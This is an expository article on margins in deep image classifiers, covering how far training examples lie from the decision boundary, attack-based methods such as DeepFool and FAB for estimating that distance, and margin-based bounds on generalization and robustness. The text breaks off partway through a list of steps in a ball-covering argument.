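# Input-space margins of deep networks: how far training examples lie from the decision boundary, and what this says about generalization and robustness

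## What a margin is, and the three places to measure it

A margin measures how far an example is from a change in the class a classifier assigns to it. A classifier assigns each input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of classes. A neural network does this by computing a score for each class, also called a logit, and predicting the class with the highest score. The inputs at which the two highest scores are equal form the decision boundary. In CIFAR-10, a standard research collection of photographs in ten classes, each image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so it is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. The decision boundary divides that space into regions, one for cats, one for trucks and so on.

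Generalization is one of two reasons researchers care about margins. A network's training error is the share of its training examples that it misclassifies, its test error is the same share on examples kept out of training, and its generalization gap is training accuracy minus test accuracy. Training error alone reveals little about a deep network. Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues (2018) point out in *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* that such networks can fit randomly labelled data perfectly and then do very badly on new data. A margin gives more information than a count of right and wrong answers, and measuring it doesn't require a test set.

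The other reason is adversarial robustness, which means keeping the same prediction under every input change up to a stated size. Robustness depends on the worst such change to a single example, whereas test error is measured on fresh examples from the same source as the training data. A network with excellent test accuracy may still switch its answer after a change that no person would notice.

### Output, hidden and input margins

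Write f_k(x) for the score of class k on input x, and y for the correct class. The output margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score:

f_y(x) − max f_k(x), over all k ≠ y.

The output margin is positive when the network classifies an example correctly and negative when it misclassifies it. One forward pass gives its exact value, in whatever units the scores have.

The input margin is a distance. Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*, define the distance from x to the boundary between classes i and j as the length of the smallest change δ that produces a tie:

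min ‖δ‖ such that f_i(x + δ) = f_j(x + δ).

For a correctly classified example, the input margin is the smallest of these distances over all rivals of the correct class. Measuring distance requires a norm. The Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values, while the maximum norm is the largest change to any one value. No practical method computes the input margin of a deep network exactly, so researchers estimate it.

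A hidden margin is the same distance measured at a hidden layer. Each layer of a deep network turns one list of numbers (an activation vector) into the next, so the layers after any hidden layer form a classifier that takes that layer's activation vector as input. The hidden margin is how far this vector must move to produce a tie. At the last hidden layer the remaining classifier is linear, and *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact distance. Under the Euclidean norm, the distance to the boundary between classes i and j is (f_i − f_j) / ‖w_i − w_j‖, where w_i and w_j are the final layer's weight vectors for the two classes. If all pairs of weight vectors are equally far apart, the output margin is this hidden margin times a constant. At earlier layers the remaining network is nonlinear, so the formula fails. At any hidden layer, the nearest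 activation vector that produces a tie may be one that no actual input produces.

The literature uses "margin" interchangeably for output, input and hidden margins, as Mouton, Theunissen and Davel (2023) complain in *Input margins can predict generalization too*. *Neural Expansion* (2026) reserves "margin" for the output margin and uses "generalization interval" for the distance from an input, in a chosen direction, to the point where the prediction changes. The input margin is then the shortest generalization interval over all directions. Elsayed and colleagues also use "the margin" for the smallest distance to the decision boundary in a whole training set.

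### An input margin is a robust radius

An input margin of at least r is equivalent to robustness to every change smaller than r. Suppose the nearest boundary point lies at distance r from x, and δ is a change shorter than r. The scores vary continuously along the straight line from x to x + δ, so the top class could change only by passing through a tie. That tie would be a boundary point closer than r, which contradicts the assumption. A change just longer than r can carry the input across the boundary, unless the boundary merely touches at that point without separating two classes. Ngnawé and colleagues state that the size of the smallest class-changing perturbation equals the largest radius within which the prediction is constant, which they also call the robust radius.

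By the same identity, robust accuracy at perturbation size ε is the share of test examples that the network classifies correctly and whose input margin exceeds ε. To check their distance estimates, Ngnawé and colleagues compared this share with the robust accuracy that AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, gave for the same models. The average difference was 1.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.48 points on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

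Any claim about the size of a margin has to state the norm. A maximum-norm distance of ε = 8/255 is about 0.03 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by that much produces a change of Euclidean length about 1.74. So a maximum-norm margin of 0.03 guarantees a Euclidean margin of only 0.03, while guaranteeing that maximum-norm margin takes a Euclidean margin of about 1.74.

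### The linear case, where everything is exact

Most intuitions about margins come from the support vector machine. In its simplest form, it separates two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, by the sign of a score w·x + b. The boundary is the flat surface (hyperplane) where w·x + b = 0.

Adams derives the distance from a point x to the linear boundary w·x + b = 0 in *Classifying by Maximizing the Margin*. Every point on the boundary has the same value of w·x, namely −b, so w is perpendicular to the line between any two of them, and hence to the whole boundary. The shortest path from x to the boundary is therefore parallel to w. Moving a distance r against w leads to the point x − r w/‖w‖. Setting the score w·x + b to zero at that point and solving for r gives (w·x + b)/‖w‖, or |w·x + b|/‖w‖ for a point on either side. With w = (3, 4), b = −5 and x = (3, 4), the score is 20, the norm of w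 is 5, and the distance is 4.

Doubling w and b raises the score to 40 and the norm to 10, but the distance is still 4. Stanford's machine-learning course notes call y(w·x + b) the functional margin and the distance the geometric margin. To find the boundary whose distance to the closest training example is as large as possible, they use this freedom of scale to set the smallest functional margin to 1. The smallest distance is then 1/‖w‖, so maximizing it means minimizing ‖w‖ while keeping y(w·x + b) ≥ 1 for every example. Standard software solves this kind of problem efficiently.

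Cortes and Vapnik (1995), in *Support-Vector Networks*, gave the method its name. The support vectors are the training examples closest to the boundary, and they alone determine it. The paper also cites a bound that gives a reason to expect good generalization. When the data are separable, the expected test error is at most the expected number of support vectors divided by the number of training examples. The dimension of the space does not appear in this bound. In their experiments the ratio could be as low as 0.03, and the boundary generalized well in a space of a billion dimensions.

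Cortes and Vapnik sent each input through a nonlinear map, chosen before training, and separated the classes in the resulting feature space rather than in the input space. The exact margin of such a machine is thus closer to a hidden margin of a network than to an input margin. A deep network learns its map along with the boundary. The best available analogue of the formula in input space, the score difference divided by the norm of its gradient, only approximates the margin.

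### One network, multiplied by ten

As in the linear case, multiplying any network's scores by a positive constant changes its output margin without moving its decision boundaries. Suppose a network gives an image the scores 7, 5 and 1 for cat, dog and truck, so its output margin is 2. Multiplying all the weights and biases of the final layer by ten changes the scores to 70, 50 and 10, and the output margin to 20. But 10f_i = 10f_j exactly where f_i = f_j, so no boundary moves, in input space or at any hidden layer. The predictions, test error, input margins and hidden margins all stay the same. The network only appears more confident, because the softmax probability of "cat" rises from about 0.88 to more than 0.99999.

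Comparing the raw output margins of two networks is therefore meaningless unless each margin is divided by a measure of scale. *Understanding Nonlinear Implicit Bias via Region Counts in Input Space* (2025) extends the objection to more elaborate measures built from norms and margins, which a suitable change of weights can also shift. Hidden margins have a similar problem, since rescaling one layer and undoing it in the next changes the distances in between. Input margins don't have this problem because the units of the input are fixed.

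### From the smallest margin to the whole distribution

The support vector machine maximizes the smallest margin in the training set. One mislabelled example can distort that minimum, and Cortes and Vapnik's "soft" version already allowed for errors. Work on boosting gave a stronger reason to look at all the margins.

AdaBoost, the best-known boosting algorithm, trains simple classifiers one after another. Each round puts more weight on the examples that the current collection gets wrong, and the final prediction is a weighted vote. *Boosting the Margin* (Schapire, Freund and colleagues, 1998) ran AdaBoost with decision trees on a dataset of letters. The training error was zero after five trees, but the test error kept falling, from 8.4% at round 5 to 3.1% at round 1,000. By then the combined classifier contained more than two million tree nodes, which by the usual reasoning about complexity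 should have made the test error worse.

Their explanation rests on the vote margin, which is the share of the vote for the correct class minus the largest share for any other class, and ranges from −1 to 1. It is an output margin that is already normalized, because the vote weights sum to one. At round 5, about 7.7% of the training examples had a vote margin below 0.5, and by round 100 none did. This improvement was visible in the margin distribution but not in the training error.

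They backed this with a theorem. In simplified form, for any threshold θ above zero, with high probability,

test error ≤ (share of training examples with margin ≤ θ) + a term of order √(d / (mθ²)),

up to logarithmic factors, where m is the number of training examples and d measures the complexity of the individual voters. The number of voters is absent. The idea of the proof is that a small committee, drawn at random from the voters according to their weights, will usually reproduce the full vote wherever the margin is wide. Small committees are simple objects, and simple objects that fit the training data tend to generalize.

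The distribution of margins matters because θ can be chosen freely. Suppose 2% of the examples have margins near 0.01 and the rest exceed 0.5. A bound tied to the smallest margin must use θ = 0.01. Using θ = 0.5 instead adds two percentage points to the first term but shrinks the second fiftyfold. Schapire and colleagues conceded that their bounds were too loose for quantitative predictions and offered them as an explanation of the shape of the curves.

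The statistician Leo Breiman soon challenged this account with arc-gv, a variant of AdaBoost that directly increases the smallest margin. It produced consistently higher margins than AdaBoost but worse test error. Reyzin and Schapire (2006), in *How Boosting the Margin Can Also Boost Classifier Complexity*, repeated the experiment for 500 rounds, using trees with exactly 16 leaves, and found the same thing. Each cell below gives the AdaBoost result first and the arc-gv result second.

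| Dataset | Test error (%) | Smallest margin | Average tree depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 2.46 / 3.04 | 0.61 / 0.64 | 7.86 / 9.71 |
| Ionosphere | 3.46 / 7.69 | 0.77 / 0.97 | 7.23 / 8.89 |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 0.96 / 1.76 | 0.88 / 0.95 | 7.41 / 7.47 |
| Digits 4 and 9 | 2.04 / 2.38 | 0.49 / 0.53 | 6.70 / 7.39 |
| Splice | 3.18 / 3.45 | 0.42 / 0.46 | 6.67 / 7.12 |

The last column gives their answer to Breiman, which is that arc-gv achieved its margins with deeper trees. Deeper trees are more complex even with the same number of leaves, and the theorem's bound loosens as complexity, measured by d, increases. This explanation fits four of the rows well. On the digits 1 and 7, however, the error nearly doubles even though the depths hardly differ, so depth cannot fully explain the increase there.

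They then switched to decision stumps, which are trees with a single split, so neither algorithm could build more complex trees than the other. Arc-gv still had the larger minimum margin on three of the five datasets, but AdaBoost had the larger average margin on all five (0.27 against 0.07 on breast cancer) and the lower test error on four, mostly by small amounts. Margins are therefore comparable only between classifiers of similar complexity, and even then one classifier can have a larger minimum margin but a smaller average. The theory is still incomplete, because later experiments improved an ensemble's whole margin distribution at fixed complexity without improving its results on test data.

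Wang, Sugiyama and colleagues proved a sharper bound than the one Breiman had based on the smallest margin, and concluded that the smallest margin may not be crucial. *Tight Margin-Based Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers over Finite Hypothesis Sets* (2025) establishes, up to constants, how the bound must depend on the share of examples at a given margin when the sample is large and the set of possible voters is finite. *Tight Generalization Bound for AdaBoost* (Høgsgaard, 2026) still relies on the smallest margin. It derives AdaBoost's worst-case error rate using only the fact that, after enough rounds, every training example has at least a certain vote margin. However, a worst-case rate over all possible data doesn't rank particular classifiers, and the distribution of margins is more useful for that.

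Jiang and colleagues apply this lesson to deep networks. They call the smallest distance "brittle and sensitive to outliers" and instead summarize the distribution, for example by its quartiles. Even an average can hide differences between kinds of sample. Theunissen, Mouton and Davel (*The Missing Margin*, 2023) corrupted training images and labels with noise and found that several kinds of sample end up with consistently small margins but affect generalization in different ways.

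### Two hopes

Theorems link large margins to good generalization for support vector machines and for voting classifiers, each with its own definition of margin and its own correction for complexity. It is much less clear whether this link holds for the input margins of deep networks. Mouton and colleagues report that ordinary input margins do not in general predict which networks generalize. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured distances from 100 CIFAR-10 test images to the decision boundary and found that the training method affected them far more than architecture or test accuracy did.

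It would help if a large margin in one place implied large margins in the others, because output margins are easy to compute and input margins are intractable. If the difference between the top two scores can change by at most L per unit of distance, an output margin of m guarantees an input margin of at least m/L. But multiplying the scores by ten multiplies both m and L by ten, so the output margin grows while the guaranteed distance stays the same. For a deep network, L may also be so large that the guarantee is too weak to be useful. Ngnawé and colleagues tested whether output and input margins put examples in the same order, which is a weaker requirement. In most of their networks, all trained specifically for robustness, the two orderings agreed well, with Kendall's rank correlation (1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones) reaching 0.86. The two exceptions were trained with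 methods designed to enlarge input margins.

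## Estimating the distance to the decision boundary

The input margin of a deep network is simple to define but very hard to compute. Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive values unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. For any fixed pattern of active and inactive units, the network is a linear function, and the nearest boundary point is easy to find. But n units allow up to 2ⁿ patterns, each valid in its own region of the input space, and the nearest boundary point could lie in any region near the example. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019) describes the search as non-convex and NP-hard. A non-convex search can get stuck at a boundary point that is closer than its neighbours but not the closest of all, and NP-hardness means that no known algorithm has a running time that stays manageable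 in every case as networks grow.

For small networks, the margin can be computed exactly. A verifier program can treat each unit's state as a yes-or-no variable and either find a tie within a given distance r or prove that there is none. Repeating this with larger and smaller r gives the margin to any desired precision. In 2024 Ngnawé and colleagues put the practical limit of exact methods at about 100,000 activations. Faster verifiers simplify the problem and certify a safe distance that is usually smaller than the true margin, but they also worked poorly on large networks.

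### The linearized margin

The cheapest approximation treats the network as if it were linear around the example. Let g(x) = f_i(x) − f_j(x) be the score of the predicted class i minus that of a rival j, so that g is positive at x and zero at a tie. For a small change δ,

g(x + δ) ≈ g(x) + ∇g(x)·δ,

where the gradient ∇g(x) lists how fast g changes with each input coordinate. Setting the right-hand side to zero gives the condition for a tie in the linearized network:

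∇g(x)·δ = −g(x).

Many changes δ satisfy this, and the margin is the length of the shortest one. Length can be any p-norm, ‖δ‖_p = (Σ|δ_k|^p)^(1/p), with p at least 1. The Euclidean norm has p = 2, and the maximum norm is the limit as p goes to infinity.

To find the shortest δ, ask how far a change of length 1 can lower the linearized score. By definition, the answer is the dual norm of the gradient, which is the largest value of ∇g(x)·v over all v with ‖v‖_p ≤ 1. A change of length r can then lower the score by at most r times the dual norm, and the best direction achieves exactly that. Since the score has to fall by g(x), the required length is g(x) divided by the dual norm. A standard result, Hölder's inequality, identifies the dual of the p-norm as the q-norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1. This gives the formula that Elsayed and colleagues use:

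linearized margin = |f_i(x) − f_j(x)| / ‖∇f_i(x) − ∇f_j(x)‖_q.

The formula is exact for a linear score. In the earlier example, the score g = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5 equals 20 at the point (3, 4), and its gradient is (3, 4). The distance to the boundary depends on the norm used to measure it.

| Norm for the distance | Dual norm of the gradient | Distance | Nearest boundary point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-norm | √(3² + 4²) = 5 | 4 | (0.6, 0.8) |
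| Maximum norm | 3 + 4 = 7 | 20/7 ≈ 2.86 | (1/7, 8/7) |
| 1-norm | max(3, 4) = 4 | 5 | (3, −1) |

Under the maximum norm, every coordinate can move by the full amount at once, so their effects add up. The 1-norm sums the sizes of all the changes, so the shortest way to the boundary is to change only the most sensitive coordinate.

With more than two classes, there is one such quotient for each competing class, and the linearized margin is the smallest of them. The class with the nearest boundary may not be the runner-up. For example, if the runner-up scores 2 points below the top class with a gradient norm of 1, and another class scores 3 points below with a gradient norm of 3, the estimated distances to their boundaries are 2 and 1.

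The same derivation works at a hidden layer, with the activation vector h in place of x and gradients taken with respect to h. The formula gives the exact distance stated earlier at the last hidden layer, and an approximation at the layers before it. Computing the gradients at every layer takes one forward pass, plus one backward pass per rival class. This is fast enough to compute the linearized margin for a whole training set, and even during training, as Elsayed and colleagues do. They add a tiny constant to the denominator in case the gradient is close to zero.

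### Errors in both directions

In one dimension, the true distance to the boundary is the score divided by the average slope between the example and the boundary. The linearized margin divides the score by the slope at the example. It is therefore too small if the slope at the example is steeper than the average, and too large if it is flatter.

For g = x² − 1 at x = 2, the score is 3 and the slope is 4, so the estimate is 0.75. The boundary is at x = 1, so the true distance is 1. For g = 1 − exp(−x) at the same point, the score is about 0.865 and the slope about 0.135, so the estimate is about 6.4. The boundary is at x = 0, so the true distance is 2. The estimate is too large because the score has saturated, meaning it has nearly reached its ceiling of 1 and the curve is almost flat. The estimate at any positive x is exp(x) − 1, so the error grows quickly with distance. At x = 5, the estimate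 is about 147, while the true distance is 5.

Saturation is a good reason to linearize the raw scores instead of the softmax probabilities. Two classes have equal probabilities exactly where they have equal scores, so the boundary is the same either way. Suppose the linear g in the table is the difference between the two scores of a two-class network. At (3, 4) the probabilities differ by almost exactly 1, and their difference has almost no slope. Dividing that difference by its slope gives an estimated distance to the boundary of about 49 million units, while the true distance is 4 units.

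Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, has the same weakness because it depends on these probabilities. Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume*, used the gradient of the loss to look for nearby boundary points. They found that this gradient was often vanishingly small, and sometimes came out as exactly zero, at points far from the boundary in networks trained long past their best test loss. They advise using a different method in such cases. Raw scores avoid the flattening that softmax adds, though saturating units inside a network can still flatten them.

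Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019), in *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, found that linearization can instead underestimate the distance. They trained a network with 12 hidden layers to tell ships from planes in CIFAR-10, and compared its linearized margins with distances from a much more thorough search. The linearized margin was too small by a factor of about 2 at distances below 0.01, and by a factor that sometimes reached 20 or more at larger distances. They conclude that the approximation, which Elsayed and colleagues and the predictor of Jiang and colleagues both rely on, can be unreliable.

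The factor of 20 comes from one small network that used smooth units instead of ReLUs and took 200 numbers summarizing each image as input instead of the pixels, so it may not carry over to other networks. It does show that the error can vary a great deal within one network. Dividing every margin by the same factor would leave the shape of the margin distribution unchanged, but an error that grows with distance squeezes the large margins together. A measure needs accurate distances to certify robustness, but not to predict generalization, as long as its errors are similar from one network to the next.

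The same experiment suggests that the estimate can be improved with little computation by keeping the direction of the linearized step but not its length. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary moved along that direction until the network's scores tied. On average, the resulting distance was only 1.06 times the distance to the closest point they had found. For 7% of the images, however, the path left the range of valid pixel values before it reached a boundary.

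### DeepFool: linearize, step, repeat

Another remedy is to take the linearized step, compute the gradient again at the new point, and continue. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, turned this into an algorithm for networks with any number of classes. At each step it

1. computes the linearized distance from the current point to the boundary with every rival class;
2. moves to the nearest of these linearized boundaries;
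3. stops if the predicted class has changed, and otherwise repeats.

The estimated margin is the length of the total displacement. Because the steps often converge to a point on the boundary, the algorithm lengthens the total displacement by 2% at the end to move the input across. The algorithm also works for other norms if the first step uses the dual norm and the second is changed to match. Restricting the steps to chosen directions gives an estimate of a constrained margin.

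With a single input coordinate, DeepFool is Newton's method for finding where a function equals zero. For g = x² − 1, the first step goes from 2 to 1.25. The score there is 0.5625 and the slope is 2.5, so the second step is 0.225 long and the total distance moved is 0.975. A third step brings the total to 0.9997, close to the true distance of 1. Repeating the step doesn't help in the saturated example, because the first step goes from 2 to about −4.4, past the boundary at 0. The class has changed, so the algorithm stops and returns a distance of about 6.4, before adding the extra 2%.

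On one CIFAR-10 network, the changes DeepFool found averaged 2.3% of the image's Euclidean length. An earlier optimization method found changes averaging 2.4%, but took more than 50 seconds per image, compared with 1.1 seconds for DeepFool. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues say that the algorithm is greedy and may miss the smallest change.

DeepFool can miss the nearest boundary point. For example, suppose the boundary is the parabola x₂ = x₁², with the score g = x₁² − x₂, and the starting point is (2, 0). The linearized margin is 4/√17, or about 0.97. DeepFool converges to the boundary point (0.66, 0.44), at a distance of 1.41, but the nearest boundary point is (0.84, 0.70), at a distance of 1.36. Each step is the shortest route from the current point to the current linearized boundary, but the algorithm does not minimize the length of the steps' sum.

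### Searching for the closest boundary point

FAB, Croce and Hein's attack, corrects this by using the original example at every step. Like DeepFool, it linearizes the scores at the current point and picks the nearest boundary with another class. It then finds two points on that linearized boundary, the one closest to the current point and the one closest to the original example, and moves to a weighted average of the two.

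In the parabola example, linearizing at DeepFool's final point gives a straight line through (0.66, 0.44). The point on this line closest to the original example is (0.94, 0.80). The true nearest boundary point lies almost on the segment between these two points, so averaging them is sensible. FAB gives more weight, up to a fixed limit, to the original example when the current point is far from the linearized boundary.

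Three further steps shorten the distance FAB finds. Whenever FAB reaches a misclassified point, it moves a tenth of the way back towards the original and resumes the search from there. At the end, it searches the line between the original and the best point found for the place where the class scores are equal. It can also restart from random points near the original to widen the search.

All of FAB's calculations keep the pixel values within their valid range. Croce and Hein prove that multiplying all the scores by a positive constant doesn't change FAB's result. Attacks that follow the gradient of the cross-entropy loss lack this property, because the gradient can vanish when the scores are scaled up.

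Yousefzadeh and O'Leary used general-purpose optimization software instead. They call any point on the decision boundary a flip point, and look for the closest one by minimizing the distance to the example while requiring that the two chosen classes tie and no other class scores higher. Different optimization programs almost always found the same point, with any one program finding a closer point than the others on fewer than 5% of images. This agreement suggests, but doesn't prove, that the point is the closest. In their earlier paper, *Interpreting Neural Networks Using Flip Points* (2019), the search took less than a second per image on a laptop. Paiton and colleagues measured distances for larger CIFAR-10 networks in a similar way, using one of the same programs.

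These minimum-distance attacks return a distance for each example, and therefore a margin distribution. The more common kind of attack looks for any misclassified point within a fixed distance. In one of Yousefzadeh and O'Leary's examples, such an attack, limited to distance 0.5, found a point at 0.494, although there was a flip point at 0.178. For another image, the closest flip point they found was 2.14 away, so an attack with the same limit would fail without measuring the distance to the boundary.

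Newer attacks have appeared since FAB. *AttackBench* (2024) warned that researchers had usually shown their own attack to be the best by using different settings and computing budgets, and it compared attacks under a common budget. Building on this, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) used seven minimum-distance methods in *Adversarial Frontiers*, not including DeepFool or FAB. For each image, they keep the smallest distance that any method finds. They then choose combinations of attacks that come close to this best result within a limited number of forward and backward passes through the network.

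With 12,000 passes per image, their combination for the Euclidean norm did at least as well as AutoAttack on 12 of 13 networks that were not used to choose it. For the maximum norm, it did so on 10 of 13. The comparison uses the best result from the pool as its reference, so the true margins could be even smaller.

Scionis and colleagues plot robust accuracy against the perturbation size ε. This curve is another form of the margin distribution, and the area under it is the average margin if misclassified images count as zero. The curves of different networks can cross. Changing ε from its usual value moved 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks by at least five places in the ranking for Euclidean perturbations. As with boosting, a single point of the margin distribution can rank classifiers differently than the whole distribution does.

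### Bounds from above and below

Any input with a different predicted class gives an upper bound on the input margin. The straight line from the example to that input must pass through a tie, so the nearest tie can't be farther away than the input. Repeatedly halving the segment locates a crossing and tightens the bound. In the saturated example, such a search between 2 and −4.4 would reduce DeepFool's 6.4 to the correct distance of 2. The distances from DeepFool, FAB and flip-point searches are all upper bounds, so a weak search makes a network look more robust than it is.

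A lower bound requires a limit on how fast the scores can change. As noted earlier, a limit on the difference between the top two scores is enough, and a limit on the whole score vector leads to one. Suppose the vector of all scores f is L-Lipschitz in the Euclidean norm, which means that

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖₂ ≤ L‖x − x′‖₂

for all inputs x and x′. If two of the scores change by a and b, their difference changes by |a − b| ≤ √2 · √(a² + b²), and the last square root is at most the length of the change in the whole score vector. The difference can therefore change by at most √2 · L per unit of distance. So for a correctly classified example with output margin m, the distance d to the boundary satisfies

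d ≥ m / (√2 · L).

The factor √2 appears because one score can fall while the other rises. With an output margin of 10 and L = 5, the nearest boundary is at least 1.41 away. *FragileFlow* (2026) contains a closely related result, that the prediction can't change as long as every score moves by less than half the output margin.

A useful L is hard to find. Computing the smallest valid constant for a deep network is NP-hard. Multiplying the largest stretching factors of all the layers gives a valid constant, but it is usually far too large because any one input is unlikely to trigger the maximum stretch in every layer. If each layer's factor is twice the stretch that occurs on actual inputs, the product over ten layers is too large by a factor of 1,024, and the guaranteed distance is too small by the same factor.

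The linearized margin is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the distance to the boundary, as the two one-dimensional examples show. *Neural Expansion* derives a lower bound of a similar form by subtracting an allowance δ for the linearization error from the output margin before dividing. The bound holds only if the error stays below δ, which the theorem assumes. In a network trained on handwritten digits, the same paper found that the linear approximation remained accurate about three times as far in the least sensitive directions as in the most sensitive ones, where one would expect to find the nearest boundary.

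### When the output margin gives the right order

For some purposes the order of the margins is enough. To find the test images that an attacker could most easily change, for instance, one needs to know only which input margins are smallest. Ngnawé and colleagues call a network margin-consistent if its output and input margins put all examples in the same order:

input margin of x₁ ≤ input margin of x₂ exactly when output margin of x₁ ≤ output margin of x₂.

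In this definition, the output margin is the gap between the two highest scores, whether or not the prediction is correct.

They prove that the output margin can replace the input margin for detecting fragile predictions exactly when the network is margin-consistent, meaning that both margins rank examples in the same order. Call an example fragile if its input margin is at most ε. In a margin-consistent network, take the fragile example with the largest input margin and use its output margin as a cut-off. Because the two orders agree, the examples at or below the cut-off are exactly the fragile ones. For the converse, suppose that the two margins rank a pair of examples in opposite orders, and set ε to the smaller of the pair's input margins. Only one of the pair is then fragile, but the other has an output margin that is no larger, so any cut-off that includes the fragile example includes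 both.

A Lipschitz constant doesn't guarantee that input and output margins rank examples in the same order. Suppose two examples have input margins of 1 and 2 and output margins of 0.9 and 0.5. Both satisfy the Lipschitz inequality with L = 1, but the example with the larger input margin has the smaller output margin.

Ngnawé and colleagues ran FAB without a distance limit on 32 robustly trained networks, using all 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. In 30 of the networks, Kendall's rank correlation between output margins and estimated input margins was between 0.68 and 0.86. A correlation of 0.86 means that ranking images by either margin gives the same order for about 93% of pairs. The correlations were similar for networks trained under the Euclidean norm (0.66 to 0.80) and for five ImageNet networks (0.63 to 0.78).

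The input margins here are upper bounds from a single attack, FAB. They agree with AutoAttack's results, which is good evidence that they are about right, though not fully independent because AutoAttack includes a version of FAB.

The two exceptions, the networks trained to enlarge input margins, had correlations of only 0.28 and 0.43. Ngnawé and colleagues set each network's cut-off to flag 95% of the images with a maximum-norm margin of at most 8/255. These cut-offs also flagged about 83% of the robust images in the two exceptions, compared with 12% to 33% in the other networks.

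Unequal distances between the final layer's weight vectors don't explain the exceptions. Using the exact margin at the last hidden layer raised the correlations only to 0.32 and 0.45. The predictions of a small network trained to estimate the input margin from that layer's activations reached correlations of 0.57 and 0.62. So the activations contain information about the input margin that is missing from the output margin.

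Two networks are weak evidence that enlarging input margins breaks the link. A Euclidean version of the network with the lowest correlation had a correlation of 0.66, the lowest in its group but close to the rest. Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that margin consistency arises when the layers before the last preserve distances, up to a constant factor, in the directions that lead to the boundary. In the networks they examined, the distance between an image and its nearest adversarial example was indeed correlated with the distance between the activation vectors of the two.

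Margin consistency concerns the order of examples within one network, so it doesn't make output margins comparable between networks. For the same distance of 8/255, the cut-off that caught 95% of the fragile images was an output margin of 1.2 in one CIFAR-10 network and 11.0 in another. Within a single network, though, the property makes it possible to estimate robust accuracy with far fewer attacks. Ngnawé and colleagues attacked only 500 randomly chosen images to set a cut-off, then counted the correctly classified test images above it. For the margin-consistent networks, the resulting estimate was close to the published robust accuracy.

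All this evidence comes from networks trained for robustness, while most research on margins and generalization uses ordinary networks. Ngnawé and colleagues excluded ordinary networks because nearly every example in them is fragile, so there is little point in identifying the fragile ones. *Margin-Consistent Deep Subtyping of Invasive Lung Adenocarcinoma via Perturbation Fidelity* (2026), which applies the idea to classifying lung cancers from tissue slides, has the same restriction. Long training may also weaken the link between output margins and input margins. As training continues after training error reaches zero, the last hidden layer's activation vectors tend to collapse towards a single point per class. If the collapse were complete, all examples of a class would have the same output margin, however much their input margins differed.

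## Why a large margin should limit test error

Margins are measured on the training set, while test error concerns new examples. To connect the two, all the theorems below assume that training and test examples are independent draws from the same source. A large output margin means that a coarser copy of the network would make the same predictions on the training set, and there are few possible coarse copies. A large input margin means that the network predicts the same class throughout a ball around each training example, and new examples may land in those balls.

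### The bound for output margins

The best-known bound for deep networks comes from Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*. Let A₁, …, A_L be the weight matrices of a ReLU network with L layers, and let the spectral norm ‖A‖ be the largest factor by which a matrix A can stretch a vector. Suppose that no input is longer than B in the Euclidean norm. Then, with high probability over the choice of n training examples, every such network and every threshold γ > 0 satisfy

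test error ≤ (share of training examples with output margin ≤ γ) + B·R / (γ√n),

up to constants, logarithmic factors and a small term for bad luck in the sample. R is the network's spectral complexity:

R = ‖A₁‖ · ‖A₂‖ · … · ‖A_L‖ × (a correction factor).

The threshold γ plays the same role as θ in the boosting theorem, and we can again choose the value that gives the lowest total. The product of spectral norms limits how much the network can amplify a change in its input. The correction factor depends on how widely each layer spreads its weights over its units, and it is at least L^(3/2) for a network with L layers. Quadrupling the number of examples halves the complexity term if R and γ stay the same.

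The proof replaces each weight matrix with a nearby one from a finite list. Each replacement causes a small error, which the later layers can amplify by at most the product of their spectral norms. If the accumulated error in the scores is small compared with γ, examples with output margins above γ keep their class. On those examples, the trained network behaves like one member of a finite collection, and classical statistical results bound the gap between training and test error across such a collection. A larger margin allows the list to be coarser.

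Realistic numbers make the bound very large. Suppose a network has ten layers, each with spectral norm 2, and is trained on 50,000 inputs of length 1, with γ = 10. The product of norms is 1,024 and the correction factor is at least 31.6, so the complexity term is at least 14.5, ignoring constants and logarithms. Theorists call such a bound vacuous, because an error rate can never exceed 1 anyway.

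### Why the bound divides margins by a norm

If R were not in the numerator, we could shrink the complexity term as much as we liked by rescaling the final layer, as in the earlier example of a network multiplied by ten. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) points out that a bound with unnormalized margins is therefore invalid. With R included, the numerator and γ both grow tenfold, so their ratio doesn't change.

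Bartlett and colleagues also showed that the normalization matters in practice. They trained AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10 twice, once with the true labels and once with random ones. The distributions of raw output margins looked similar, but after division by spectral complexity, the network trained on random labels had clearly smaller margins. This is the expected result, because nothing that network learned could carry over to new images. The product of norms kept growing during training after the gap between test and training error had levelled off, and dividing it by the margins removed this growth.

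By the Lipschitz inequality of the previous section, a large normalized output margin (one that is large relative to the product of spectral norms) also guarantees a large input margin. The converse doesn't follow, because the distance guaranteed by the inequality may be far smaller than the true distance to the boundary.

In a small test of the connection by Bartlett and colleagues, random noise changed the predicted class of 5.86% of images among the 100 with the lowest margins, compared with 0.04% of high-margin images. This is evidence about how images rank within one network, and random noise is a much weaker test than the worst change of the same size.

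### Covering the data with balls

Sokolić, Giryes and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Large Margin Deep Neural Networks*, start from the input margin itself. Their argument has five steps.

1. Suppose that every training example has an input margin greater than γ.
2. Cover the set of possible inputs with balls of radius γ/2, so that any two points in the same ball are at most γ apart.
3. If a ball contains a training image of a cat, any other cat in that ball is within γ of it, so the network classifies that cat correctly.
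4. Test errors can therefore occur only where a ball contains no training example of the test example's class.
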